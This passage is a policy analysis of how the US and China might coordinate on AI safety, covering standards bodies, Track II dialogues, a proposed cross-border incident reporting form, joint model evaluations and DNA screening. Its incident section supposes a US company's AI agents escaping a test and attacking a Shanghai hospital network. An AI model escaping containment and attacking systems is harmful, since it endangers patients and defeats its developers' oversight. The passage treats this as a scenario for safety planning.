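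A procedure agreed between CAISI and CnAISDA might therefore be technically sound but have no legal force. If Bessent and He agreed on one without them, it would have political backing but could be technically weak, since Bessent has only a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with AI. A more promising arrangement is for specialists to write the procedure and the political channel to adopt it. China could then add it to its filing process, and US developers could include it in the frameworks that California requires them to follow.

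International standards bodies offer another route to coordination. Two of the main ones, ISO and the IEC, have a joint committee on AI in which both China and the US take part. Companies can adopt its standards even if their governments have little contact. But its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI and does not limit a model's capabilities. Standards also take a long time to write because national delegations have to agree on the wording, while the technology changes every few months.

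There is rivalry in these bodies too. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the first Trump administration positioned NIST to compete with China there, while the Biden administration created exemptions so that US companies could work on standards alongside Chinese companies.

Unofficial expert meetings, known as Track II dialogues, have more freedom to try out a definition or a test procedure. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing between former officials, academics and people from industry. It was their eighth round, so this channel has lasted longer than the one from Geneva. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University sees such meetings as a way to build expert agreement that can later support official talks. Because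 the meetings commit no one, a consensus statement shows that the participants agreed, not that either government will act.

### The likeliest first standards

The best first candidate for a shared standard is a short form for reporting incidents that cross the border. Suppose a US company's agents escape from a test and attack a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns of this kind of misreading between countries that distrust each other. Washington would have a strong reason of its own to alert Beijing at once, so this is a case of home harm.

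Beijing can also partly verify such an alert on its own. The hospital can see the attack in its records, so if investigators later trace it to an American company, Beijing will know whether Washington sent a warning.

Companies have a self-interested reason not to report an accident that never leaves their own computers, because reporting it would embarrass them and mostly help their foreign rivals learn. A first agreement should leave these cases out, even though safety researchers might learn more from them.

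The form could be simple:

| Item | What the sender would report |
|---|---|
| Time | When the incident began, and whether it is still going on |
| System | The type of model or agent, and who runs it |
| Targets | Which networks or services it has reached |
| Cause | Accident, misuse, theft or unknown |
| Response | What the sender is doing to stop it |
| Contact | A technical specialist who is available immediately |

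Both countries could build on existing measures. Chinese guidelines sort incidents by severity, and California and New York set reporting deadlines. The World Internet Conference suggests drawing on a common reporting framework that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2025.

Coordination also depends on officials being ready to respond when the other country reports an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated channel because existing hotlines fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. These meetings would let officials practise before an emergency. A channel could still fail if one side declined to answer during a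 political dispute.

Shared test methods are the next best candidate, starting with models that anyone can download. CAISI and a Chinese institute could agree on test conditions in advance, test Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b under one written procedure, and publish their results separately. Neither developer would have to reveal anything new. If the scores differed, the institutes could check whether the procedure explained the difference before either government blamed the other.

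With Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI showed that two governments can publish a joint assessment within a week of a model's launch, though the UK and US are close allies. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries start with exchanges about methods and joint evaluations, and only later explore whether they could accept each other's results. It also recommends that testers report a model's capabilities separately from the risk that remains with its safeguards on, which would prevent much of the confusion between weak models and safe ones.

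Cybersecurity would be an awkward subject for the first tests, because each government suspects the other of hacking it and the main US benchmark for cyber ability is classified under the June executive order. The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, since neither country wants those abilities to spread to anyone else. But biological test questions can themselves be dangerous, so the institutes would probably have to share procedures and keep the questions secret.

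Biosecurity standards could cover DNA suppliers and laboratories rather than AI models. A contributor to ChinaFile sees a small but real chance of agreement on screening synthetic DNA, which would require companies that make DNA to order to check each request for dangerous sequences. Screening would help whether an attacker had used a Chinese or an American model, and inspectors could verify it by placing decoy orders. The standard would need to cover more than two countries, and the Carnegie Endowment says the same about physical security at biological laboratories.

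A shared threshold at which developers must stop is much less likely in the near future. It would require the largest sacrifices, and it would protect both countries no matter which one made them. It would also require checks on training and internal use, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe. The threshold would have to be a fixed level of danger, but DeepSeek's tiers change with its rivals' models, and several US companies let competition affect their safeguards. A few years of comparable test results would at least give negotiators a common scale for setting the threshold.
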